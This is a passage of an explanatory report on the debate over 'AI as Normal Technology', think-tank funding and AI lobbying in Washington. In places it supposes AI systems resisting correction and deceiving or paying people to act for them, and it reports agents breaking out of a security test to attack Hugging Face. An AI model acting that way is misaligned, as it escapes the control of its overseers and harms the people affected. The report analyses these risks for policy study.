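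**Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.** Intelligence is hard to define, but so is size. A long thin snake is bigger than a person by one measure and smaller by another, yet a jumbo jet is plainly bigger than both. In response to the claim that intelligence has a ceiling near the human level, the group notes that people keep breaking through supposed ceilings. In 1980, professional pundits might have seemed as good as forecasters could get, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later found amateurs who were much better.

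The group accepts that monitoring and restrictions will help control AI, even without alignment, while it is roughly as capable as people. If AI becomes much more capable than that, the group thinks the only reliable protection is a system that doesn't want to harm anyone. Computer security has a similar limit, since a good password protects you from ordinary criminals but not from a foreign intelligence service determined to get your files. Spy agencies therefore check their staff's loyalty even though they have excellent computer security.

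Narayanan and Kapoor put speculative risks in a separate class, which the group finds incoherent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, so that risk has no agreed, objective number either. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described people who doubted that COVID-19 would become a disaster because the forecasts relied on unproven assumptions, and waiting for proof turned out to be a mistake. The criticism is only partly fair, since Narayanan and Kapoor respond to speculative risks by calling for more research, as astronomers did with the asteroid YR4. But astronomers knew the date YR4 might hit, while nobody knows whether research on misalignment will be finished in time.

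**Narayanan and Kapoor see no need to plan for what comes after normal AI.** They compare such planning to preparing for computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The group answers that even if superintelligence is 50 years away, today's children will have to live with it, and that societies regularly regret starting late, as with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

The reply also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because much of it is secret. The group doubts that any account of an AI race can leave out the armed forces, since they buy their AI from the same companies that make chatbots.

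### What Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded since

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor complained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Scott Alexander's reply mostly failed to address their arguments. They said they had never claimed that biology fixes human ability. Better tools improve human forecasters too, they argued, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people with AI. They also disputed the figures on adoption. Many doctors who "use AI" use it to transcribe their notes, and in an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

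They restated their thesis in a more testable form, saying that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. On this view, AI that improved itself in the laboratory would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. They acknowledged in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI came to improve itself.

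Two months later both camps signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It grew out of a workshop where some of them spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI is normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their view would have failed if that happened within a decade. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

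The signers also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI systems will continue to be misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that current AI should not have independent control of critical systems. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors examine their models during training and at the end of it. They also wanted governments to watch for a rapid, secret rise in AI's abilities, which they all thought could be catastrophic. Some of this is hard to reconcile with the original essay, because if tests often miss misalignment, passing them is weaker evidence than the story of the paperclip robot suggests.

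Narayanan and Kapoor have also softened on some policies. In 2025 they listed export controls on chips among the nonproliferation measures that governments should reject. By May 2026 they called such controls a "modest intervention" on which reasonable people can differ, though one that would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. They thought voluntary testing before release could be worthwhile because a delay of a few months gives defenders time to prepare. In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, and that people should take that possibility seriously. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still maintained that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

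That condition narrows the disagreement a good deal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word for a future in which AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do.

### Mueller's stronger claim

Milton Mueller, who has studied information policy at Georgia Tech and elsewhere for four decades, goes further and calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance" in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. According to Georgia Tech's summary, he starts from the lack of an agreed definition. Some computer scientists use the term for AI that matches people and others for AI that surpasses them, and neither group can say exactly what human intelligence is.

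Mueller also argues that people train and direct every AI system towards a goal, so when one misbehaves the cause is a flaw in its instructions, which programmers can correct. He adds that a data centre could not defeat humanity without robots, electricity and people to maintain it, and that the laws of physics limit how much any machine can compute. He concludes that governments should regulate uses of AI one at a time, for example through copyright law for data scraping and the Food and Drug Administration for medical tools.

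Mueller's complaint about definitions is a good reason to define "AGI" in any statute that uses it, but the danger could be real even if the term is vague. The usual argument for loss of control doesn't require a machine to choose its own goals. A system pursuing a goal that people gave it could still have a reason to resist correction, and programmers can fix a fault only if they notice it and can still change the system. A machine without hands could pay or deceive people into acting for it. Physics does limit what machines can do, but Mueller would need to show that the limit is near the human level, and the summary includes no evidence of that.

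*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), written during the alarm of September 2026, argues that both the fear of rogue minds and the utopian hype rest on "broken metaphors" that misdirect public concern and the law.

### The evidence of 2026

The view's economic predictions have held up fairly well. In May Thompson pointed to average growth and unemployment below 5%. In November *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), told historians that people were adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable". *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on LessWrong, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But it treats this as the wrong question and asks whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

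The prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting now looks less likely to hold. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the ten best AI forecasters on Metaculus tied with a team of ten professionals on questions from the summer of 2026. The professionals had been far ahead in the spring of 2025. The tie doesn't refute the prediction, but another year of similar progress would.

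Both camps underestimated AI's progress in science. In a joint statement, they predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they always allowed for sudden improvements in ability and doubted only that these would quickly transform society. This reply defends their economic view better than their view on safety because, as they wrote in May, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology.

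Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview supports part of each side's case. The company shared the model with selected organisations so that they could secure their software, using a short period of nonproliferation to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor call such efforts important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended and open-weight models are only months behind. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers should see Mythos as a warning about loss of control, not misuse.

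The hardest case for the normal technology view is the break-in of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test. Nobody had deployed the agents to customers, so the harm came from development, where risks don't arise according to the thesis. A defender could answer that the agents were supposed to be isolated, and that proper containment is the kind of ordinary engineering the essay recommends. But then governments have a reason to care about what happens inside laboratories before release, and the essay favors regulating the use of AI, which leaves them little to do there beyond requiring disclosure.

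### Have officials adopted the view?

Many officials acted as if AI were normal technology before the essay existed. The Senate roadmap, which gave more space to innovation than to catastrophic risk, came out eleven months earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the United States prefers to regulate only after known harms or market failures. They believe that some version of their worldview is widely held but seldom spelled out, because it seems like common sense to those who hold it. The essay therefore cannot explain why Congress neglected extinction risk in 2023 and 2024, although it may have given officials better arguments for neglecting it afterwards.

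*AI as Normal Technology* reached influential readers. Narayanan advised a World Bank conference to improve resilience and promote diffusion, in slides with the same title. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, discussed the essay in the *New York Times*. In October 2026, after the September alarm, The Ezra Klein Show's episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* introduced it as "extremely influential".

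Not everyone thought Washington saw AI as normal. A month before the essay appeared, Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, asked why policymakers were acting as if AGI were imminent. Both descriptions can be true, because a politician can expect AGI soon and still see it mainly as an advantage to gain before China does.

Officials can also favour resilience without seeing AI as an ordinary technology. In May 2026, 35 House members signed the letter about Mythos, which asked for much of what Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend, yet several of the signers were among the members most worried about AI safety. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the letter in their May essay as a promising sign, but add that it is only a letter.

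A sincere belief that AI is a normal technology would explain why Congress has not licensed developers or paused their work, but not why it has done so little about the measures in the table that both sides accept. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers. They blame the way Washington works, because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, each of which can cause delay, while a president can restrict a few AI companies almost alone. They warn that if the government keeps neglecting resilience, it may be forced into the drastic measures they oppose.

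## What do Washington think tanks say about the risk, and who funds them?

Few members of Congress have time to read *AI as Normal Technology* and the replies to it. They mostly hear such arguments second-hand, often from think tanks, which are research organisations that try to inform or influence policy. Washington's think tanks disagree about the risk of extinction from AI as widely as computer scientists do. One foundation has paid for much of the work on extreme risks, and technology companies have given money to institutes on several sides of the argument.

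### What Congress gets from think tanks

Think tank scholars advise members of Congress on pending bills, write questions for hearings, testify, and sometimes help draft bills, according to the Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025). They also brief members on AI. In January 2026, for example, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu met experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and elsewhere to discuss AGI. The group discussed which warning signs to watch for and what "no-regrets" steps the government could take in case people lost control of an AI system (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

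Congress needs this help because few of its staff understand the technology. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* says that company-sponsored briefings fill the gap, and that many of the people who could give better advice already work for those companies. In 2026 a tech industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies (Shaw 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*).

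The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows who work in congressional offices and federal agencies.

Unlike lobbyists, think tanks don't have to register or disclose which bills they work on, and no law makes them name their donors. The Quincy Institute examined 50 prominent American think tanks and found that 18, including the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), disclosed almost nothing about who funds them.

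### Institutes that see more urgent problems

The July 2025 Brookings commentary that put nearer harms first did not dismiss the risk of extinction. It said it was "all to the good", for the time being, that policymakers had turned away from existential risk at that year's AI summit in Paris. But it also said that building superintelligence before anyone had made progress on alignment would be extremely risky, and that policymakers needed to understand the danger. These views are consistent only if there is plenty of time, and the commentary argued that there was, partly because 76% of 475 AI researchers in one survey doubted that scaling up current methods would produce AGI. AI agents now do research that the commentary said was far beyond them, so its reasoning supports preparing sooner.

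In *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, Rinehart (2024) of AEI described about a dozen meetings with people in or near the AI safety movement, nearly all of whom were motivated by existential risk. He found that people in San Francisco think about AI in terms of safety and alignment, while people in Washington think about legislation and lawsuits. Only one person he met knew of the argument that regulating AI could violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

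Rinehart is sceptical of the danger itself. He agrees with the economist Tyler Cowen that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", because any specific story about the distant future is unlikely to come true. That is a good reply to someone who is sure of one scenario, but many unlikely scenarios can add up to a substantial risk. Economists have also shown that caution keeps options open, but Rinehart points out that a society that delays a technology goes without its benefits. If advanced AI reduced mortality, he would accept "even large existential risks". Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion in a model where AI doubles people's lifespans.

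Other market-oriented writers object mainly to the way people talk about extinction. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) accept that AI can pose real threats but fear that scare tactics will push policymakers into rules that stifle useful inventions. Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute and Taylor Barkley at the Abundance Institute. The paper lists signs of a "technopanic", including talk of end times, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and silence about the drawbacks of those controls. Its main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. The complaint about ignored drawbacks is fair, but the other signs show only that a warning is alarming, and an accurate warning about something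 deadly would be too.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, hosted John Cochrane's case for fixing problems as they appear. Cato's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026), written after the November elections, covers AI's part in the campaign, AI questions on the ballot, and what the results meant for existing policy debates.

On the left, Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute thinks a financial crash is more likely than an existential catastrophe from AI. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, written in the spring of 2026, he pointed out that eight technology companies made up nearly 40% of the value of the S&P 500, and that big technology companies expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure that year, much of it borrowed. Many of the loans fall due within a few years, so a crash could come even if AI does transform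 the economy, but more slowly than investors expect.

Scherer complained that even critics of the industry, such as Bernie Sanders, had accepted its story. Sanders told the Senate in February that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity, and then met Yudkowsky. Scherer argued that language models only predict what a user expects to hear, so fears of extinction and of mass unemployment are equally speculative. His financial argument doesn't depend on this claim, which looks weaker now because AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics within months of his making it.

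### Institutes that plan for a catastrophe

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which specialises in defence and foreign policy, wants the government to find out much more about frontier models. Its November 2025 report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), recommended making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the lead agency on AI risks, with enough money to do the job. It also called for developers to tell the government more and for Congress to protect whistleblowers better.

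RAND researchers have examined what would happen if prevention failed. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) treat loss of control as something to plan for in advance, like other emergencies. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management belong at the core of a competitive national strategy. The CNAS report makes a similar appeal, and its subtitle presents managing risks as a way "to drive American leadership". An official who cares mainly about beating China can accept such advice without believing that AI threatens humanity.

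The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has published *Scaling Securely*, a set of recommendations to the executive branch, and a reporting standard for the weeks before a model's release, when companies use their most capable models internally. A company could use the same report to meet requirements in California, New York and the European Union.

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress responded with *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in Noahpinion. The institute's researchers concluded that the evidence pointed towards fully automated AI research, but they were less sure how far this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They wanted the United States and China to develop joint guidelines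 and prepare ways to verify them. They also wanted Congress to make sure that companies could keep building data centres in America, because they feared that a public backlash would otherwise produce badly reasoned bans.

*Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, goes further than any of these. It calls for a mandatory review of every frontier model before release, with more checks afterwards.

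### The network that Open Philanthropy paid for

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The movement grew out of efforts to find the most effective charities, but many of its members now work on AI because they think it could destroy humanity, as Forlini (2026) explains in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

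In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon described Open Philanthropy's reach in a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The foundation had set up a fellowship programme, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Schumer's three partners on AI, Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing AI developers, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was also a large donor to RAND and CNAS, and paid for almost all of CSET's work.

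More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Bordelon that this network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. One of them, who feared losing funding and spoke anonymously, said in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that Washington had skipped the research into whether there is a risk at all. Others worried that the focus on existential risk was drawing attention away from present harms.

Critics also saw a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funders have an interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared licensing would protect the leading companies from competitors.

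Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme doesn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or send them to particular offices. However, a 2022 Open Philanthropy document said that the fellowship would consider people who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The same document said it valued "ideological diversity". A spokesman for the foundation, Mike Levine, said that many of its grantees don't share its concerns, and that rules for frontier models would put the heaviest costs on rich companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled that people had also called its work on pandemics speculative until COVID-19.

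The best evidence of influence concerns RAND. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI. That month, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott emailed several outside policy experts a detailed plan for licensing AI developers, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. In September he testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks. Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", and the next year Romney helped propose safeguards for the largest models. Alstott stressed in his email that the plan was not a RAND report, and RAND says its rules stop donors from influencing its findings.

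The Senate roadmap of May 2024 is evidence against the charge that the network dominated how Congress thought about AI. The three senators who worked on it with Schumer all had Horizon fellows, but it never used the word "extinction". Young's office said that its fellow worked mainly on biosecurity, but that still leaves the fellows in the other two offices. Ted Lieu told Bordelon late in 2023 that he wasn't sure AI posed a threat of extinction, even though he had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on it. The network probably did help to get existential risk discussed.

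The argument about money resumed in September 2026. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI. The Pentagon also posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

### What technology companies give

Technology companies and their founders have used some of the same methods. In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed six AI fellows in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the programme's money, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. The philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who invests in AI companies, had earlier paid some of the White House science office's staff indirectly, as Winters (2022) described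 in *Playing Both Sides*.

Corporate gifts to think tanks are harder to add up, because many institutes report them only in broad ranges or not at all. The table combines the grants in Bordelon's investigation, a Financial Times count reported by the Greek news site Protothema (2022), and Brookings' published donor list (2026).

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CSET | $97 million | Grants around 2019 and in 2021 |
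| Open Philanthropy | RAND | $15.5 million | April and May 2023 |
| Open Philanthropy | First group of Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple | CNAS, Brookings, the Hudson Institute and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, combined | At least $1.2 million | 2019–20 |
| Amazon | Brookings | $500,000–$999,999 | July–December 2025 |
| Google.org | Brookings | $500,000–$999,999 | July–December 2025 |

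On these figures, Open Philanthropy gave far more than the companies did, and nearly all its grants in the table were for work on AI or biosecurity. The companies' gifts to Brookings were not labelled as being for either subject. The four companies in the Financial Times count gave when they wanted to persuade Washington that stricter competition rules would help China, an argument that has little to do with extinction. But the corporate figures are minimums, and companies also spend heavily on lobbying. Google's charity and Amazon together gave Brookings at least $1 million in six months, nearly as much as the minimum that all four companies together gave the four institutes in 2019–20.

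Totals for the other side can also mislead. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, counted $5.9 billion in spending by a network of "doomer" donors around Coefficient Giving. By the group's own count, only about a tenth of that, $611 million, went to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations. Coefficient Giving also funds much else, including malaria prevention. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the New York Post's presentation of these figures deceptive.

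Many institutes take money from both technology companies and funders concerned about AI risk. The Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs* page lists Facebook, Microsoft and Open Philanthropy among the donors. CNAS has taken money from Open Philanthropy and big technology companies.

### What a donor list can show

Donors sometimes change what a think tank publishes. Researchers who interviewed staff at institutes working on nuclear weapons found evidence of self-censorship and, in some cases, censorship by donors. One former analyst described the work as "a kind of propaganda". In 2016 CNAS took $250,000 from the United Arab Emirates for a private study of whether the country should join an agreement restricting missile and drone exports. The Emirati ambassador said afterwards that the study would help push the debate in the right direction. The Quincy Institute, which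 collected these cases, calls such arrangements rare. It also warns that its funding data can't show causation, since donors may choose institutes that already agree with them.

Think tank funding from the technology industry has caused at least one public dispute. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, the New America Foundation parted with Barry Lynn, a prominent critic of Google, in 2017, reportedly after a complaint from Schmidt, whose company was a major donor. New America denied that Google was the reason. Lynn then founded the Open Markets Institute, where Scherer now works.

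The Brookings commentary on existential risk is a more typical case, because nobody has shown that a donor had any effect on it. A note at the end discloses that Meta gives Brookings unrestricted funds, and the author says the best summary of AGI's prospects "probably" came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Although the connection looks bad, plenty of academics with no link to Meta agreed with LeCun, and readers could test his claim about AI agents without knowing who funded Brookings.

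Donors' interests aren't always obvious either. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, Moskovitz pledged to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. This removes his personal financial motive, but the charity still gains when Anthropic does well. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next large increase in safety funding depended on AI companies selling shares to the public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, also suspects that the main safety donors have much of their wealth in AI. A crash in the industry would then leave them with less to give, even though critics accuse them of wanting to shut it down.

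Funding probably affects which questions researchers study more than it affects their answers. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, told Bordelon that her superiors at a Johns Hopkins centre had pressed staff to emphasise catastrophic risks in order to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre said that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the foundation's first grant. Few companies would pay for research on whether their products might kill everyone, so without a donor like Moskovitz there might have been very little of it. The amount of this research therefore doesn't show how serious the danger is.

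### Do their proposals become bills?

Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing five months after Alstott sent his plan round Congress. Sam Altman had also publicly asked for licences, so RAND doesn't deserve all the credit. The plan never became law.

Think tanks had quicker success with the White House. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024, complained in a letter to RAND that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's September 2023 testimony. RAND's chief executive had confirmed that its staff helped with the order, though a spokesman described their part as initial recommendations for some provisions. Alstott had also worked in Biden's White House, so officials there may already have known his views.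 In 2024 RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Several 2026 bills resemble what the institutes recommend. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require frontier developers to keep the ability to shut down their models. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require dangerous capabilities and security breaches to be reported to the Commerce Department, according to *AI models are escaping their cages*, an article on Lieu's website. This is similar to CNAS's request for more information from developers. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) lists among the proposals before Congress a permanent ban on superintelligence, which is closer to Yudkowsky's position.

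The resemblance doesn't prove that think tanks wrote or inspired the bills, because ideas also pass from legislators to think tanks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found the same four measures in one frontier AI law or bill after another: a safety plan, its publication, an assessment of dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the danger. A researcher who recommends them to Congress may be repeating what state legislators have already written. Companies also supply drafts. When OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) published a marked-up copy.

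Think tank reports therefore give a fair idea of what a moderate AI bill will contain, but they are much less useful for predicting whether it will pass. Influence in favor of legislation is also easier to see than influence against it. A senator who takes the advice of RAND or CNAS may introduce a bill, while one who agrees with Rinehart or Cochrane can do nothing, and nobody will be able to tell which think tank, if any, persuaded him.

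## How has industry lobbying shaped the AI bills Congress considers?

Lobbying is better documented than the work of think tanks, because federal law requires lobbyists to report their clients, fees and subjects every quarter. The number of lobbyists working on AI has nearly tripled since ChatGPT came out. Technology companies probably helped make some members of Congress warier of strict safety rules in 2024. But they have so far failed to get what many of them wanted most, a federal law overriding state AI laws.

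### Counting lobbyists and their fees

*Generative Influence*, a report by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 people who lobbied the federal government on AI at least once in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022.

Lobbyists are counted here if their disclosure forms mention AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres, so a hospital chain's lobbyist who raised AI once counts the same as one who lobbies only on AI. Many lobbyists have several clients with an interest in AI, so the total of 6,110 lobbyist-client pairs includes some people more than once. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of these pairs. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, ahead of Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

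Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The figure is too low in that it leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists, but it also includes fees for work unrelated to AI. Firms report a single sum for everything they do for a client, so if a firm lobbied for a bank on taxes, trade and AI, the whole fee counts. The search terms were also broad, including "robotics", "big data" and "smart glasses".

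Each company's total includes its in-house lobbyists and covers every subject it lobbies on, not just AI. The table's first-quarter figures come from Munis (2026), *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress*, and its second-quarter figures come from Axios (2026), *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*.

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
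| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google and its parent, Alphabet | $4.13 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | Nearly $2 million |
| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent a record amount on lobbying in the first quarter (Bloomberg Government, *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026).

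Even these totals don't always agree. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter. But POGO's growth rates imply that Nvidia spent about $2.9 million, much more than Anthropic. Some counts may include outside firms' fees twice by adding them to a company's own reported total, which can already include them.

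Much of this money goes to issues other than extinction. In the second quarter Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety online, privacy, AI transparency and energy, among other things, while Anthropic's worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. The head of one lobbying firm told Bloomberg Government that "every client has AI embedded now." In 2025 a society of songwriters and music publishers spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic did, and it wants to protect its members' copyrights from AI companies.

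### How lobbyists influence a bill

Lobbyists mostly meet officials in private, so the best evidence of how they work comes from people who have watched them. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, reported 17 interviews with AI policy experts from January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, and the rest were with academics, researchers, grantmakers, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, including four in Europe. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. (Wei was a fellow at RAND, which had taken money from Open Philanthropy to study AI risks.)

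Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting as an important way for companies to influence AI policy. Thirteen named advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, ten named influence over academics, and nine named companies' control of information. These counts don't measure how well each channel works, and they may partly reflect the list of possible channels that Wei showed each expert beforehand.

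Companies rarely have trouble getting a meeting with lawmakers. One expert said that elected officials "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. In early 2026, six of the largest technology companies had 307 lobbyists between them, more than one for every two members of Congress. Axios (2024) reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator stepped up their visits to lawmakers' offices after the Senate roadmap came out in May 2024.

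Lobbyists can also offer knowledge that few congressional offices have. "They want to be educated," said Craig Albright of the Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Albright said educating them is the main thing his group does. The information lobbyists provide can be accurate and still serve their interests. The former congressional staffer in Wei's study recalled a hearing at which former government officials, by then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed useful information with points that suited their employer. The staffer also thought companies preferred to argue over technical details, where officials are bound to lose, as they would against generals on military statistics.

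When officials write a bill, a company may care most about a few words, such as an exemption or the amount of computing power that makes a model subject to the rules. One of Wei's interviewees said companies tried to change both in the European Union's AI Act. It is harder to find out who suggested which words to Congress, because lobbying disclosure forms list bills and subjects but not the wording requested.

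Companies also hire people who have worked in government. A former top aide to Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, and Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI Insight Forums, though the two facts may be unrelated. Lobbying firms do the same, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* describes lobbyists using their earlier government work on technology to win AI business. Wei's experts disagreed about how much this mattered in 2024, but some expected it to grow once AI laws existed, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them.

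Companies can shape the agenda before a bill is written. Wei's interviewees said companies told officials that regulation would make the US lose the race with China, that safety and innovation were opposites, and that the government should regulate particular uses of AI and leave general-purpose models alone. The last argument matters most for existential risk, because a rule about AI in hiring or medicine does nothing about a model that escapes from its developer's laboratory.

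### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when public policy is shaped to serve the industry it is meant to govern. Wei and colleagues apply the term only when a policy goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. Most of the experts did not think that American AI policy met this definition in early 2024, though many worried about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared that companies would secure weak rules or none.

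The first half of the definition is hard to apply because people who disagree about the risk from AI will disagree about what counts as capture. A lobbyist who talks a senator out of licensing has done great harm if superintelligence could kill everyone, but has prevented a useless law if the danger is negligible. Wei's interviewees suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation. All but two interviewees named preventing harm, but most of the other goals were each named by four or fewer.

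In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 examples, and the most common were arguments such as "regulation stifles innovation" and cases of companies evading or stretching existing laws. The articles covered negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, so the study offers little evidence about Congress. It also counts an argument as capture whenever a company benefits from it, even if the argument is correct, and regulation does sometimes stifle innovation.

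*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that rushing to protect the public from AI can also lead to regulatory capture, because lawmakers who don't understand the technology will turn to the dominant companies for advice and may end up with rules that suit those companies.

### The 2024 campaign

In 2024 Politico described a loosely coordinated campaign, led by IBM and Meta, to persuade Washington that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger. Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch and some smaller AI companies also took part. They argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Several had commercial reasons to oppose licensing. For example, Meta let anyone download its models for free, which a licensing law might have stopped, and Nvidia sold chips to nearly everyone who trained AI models.

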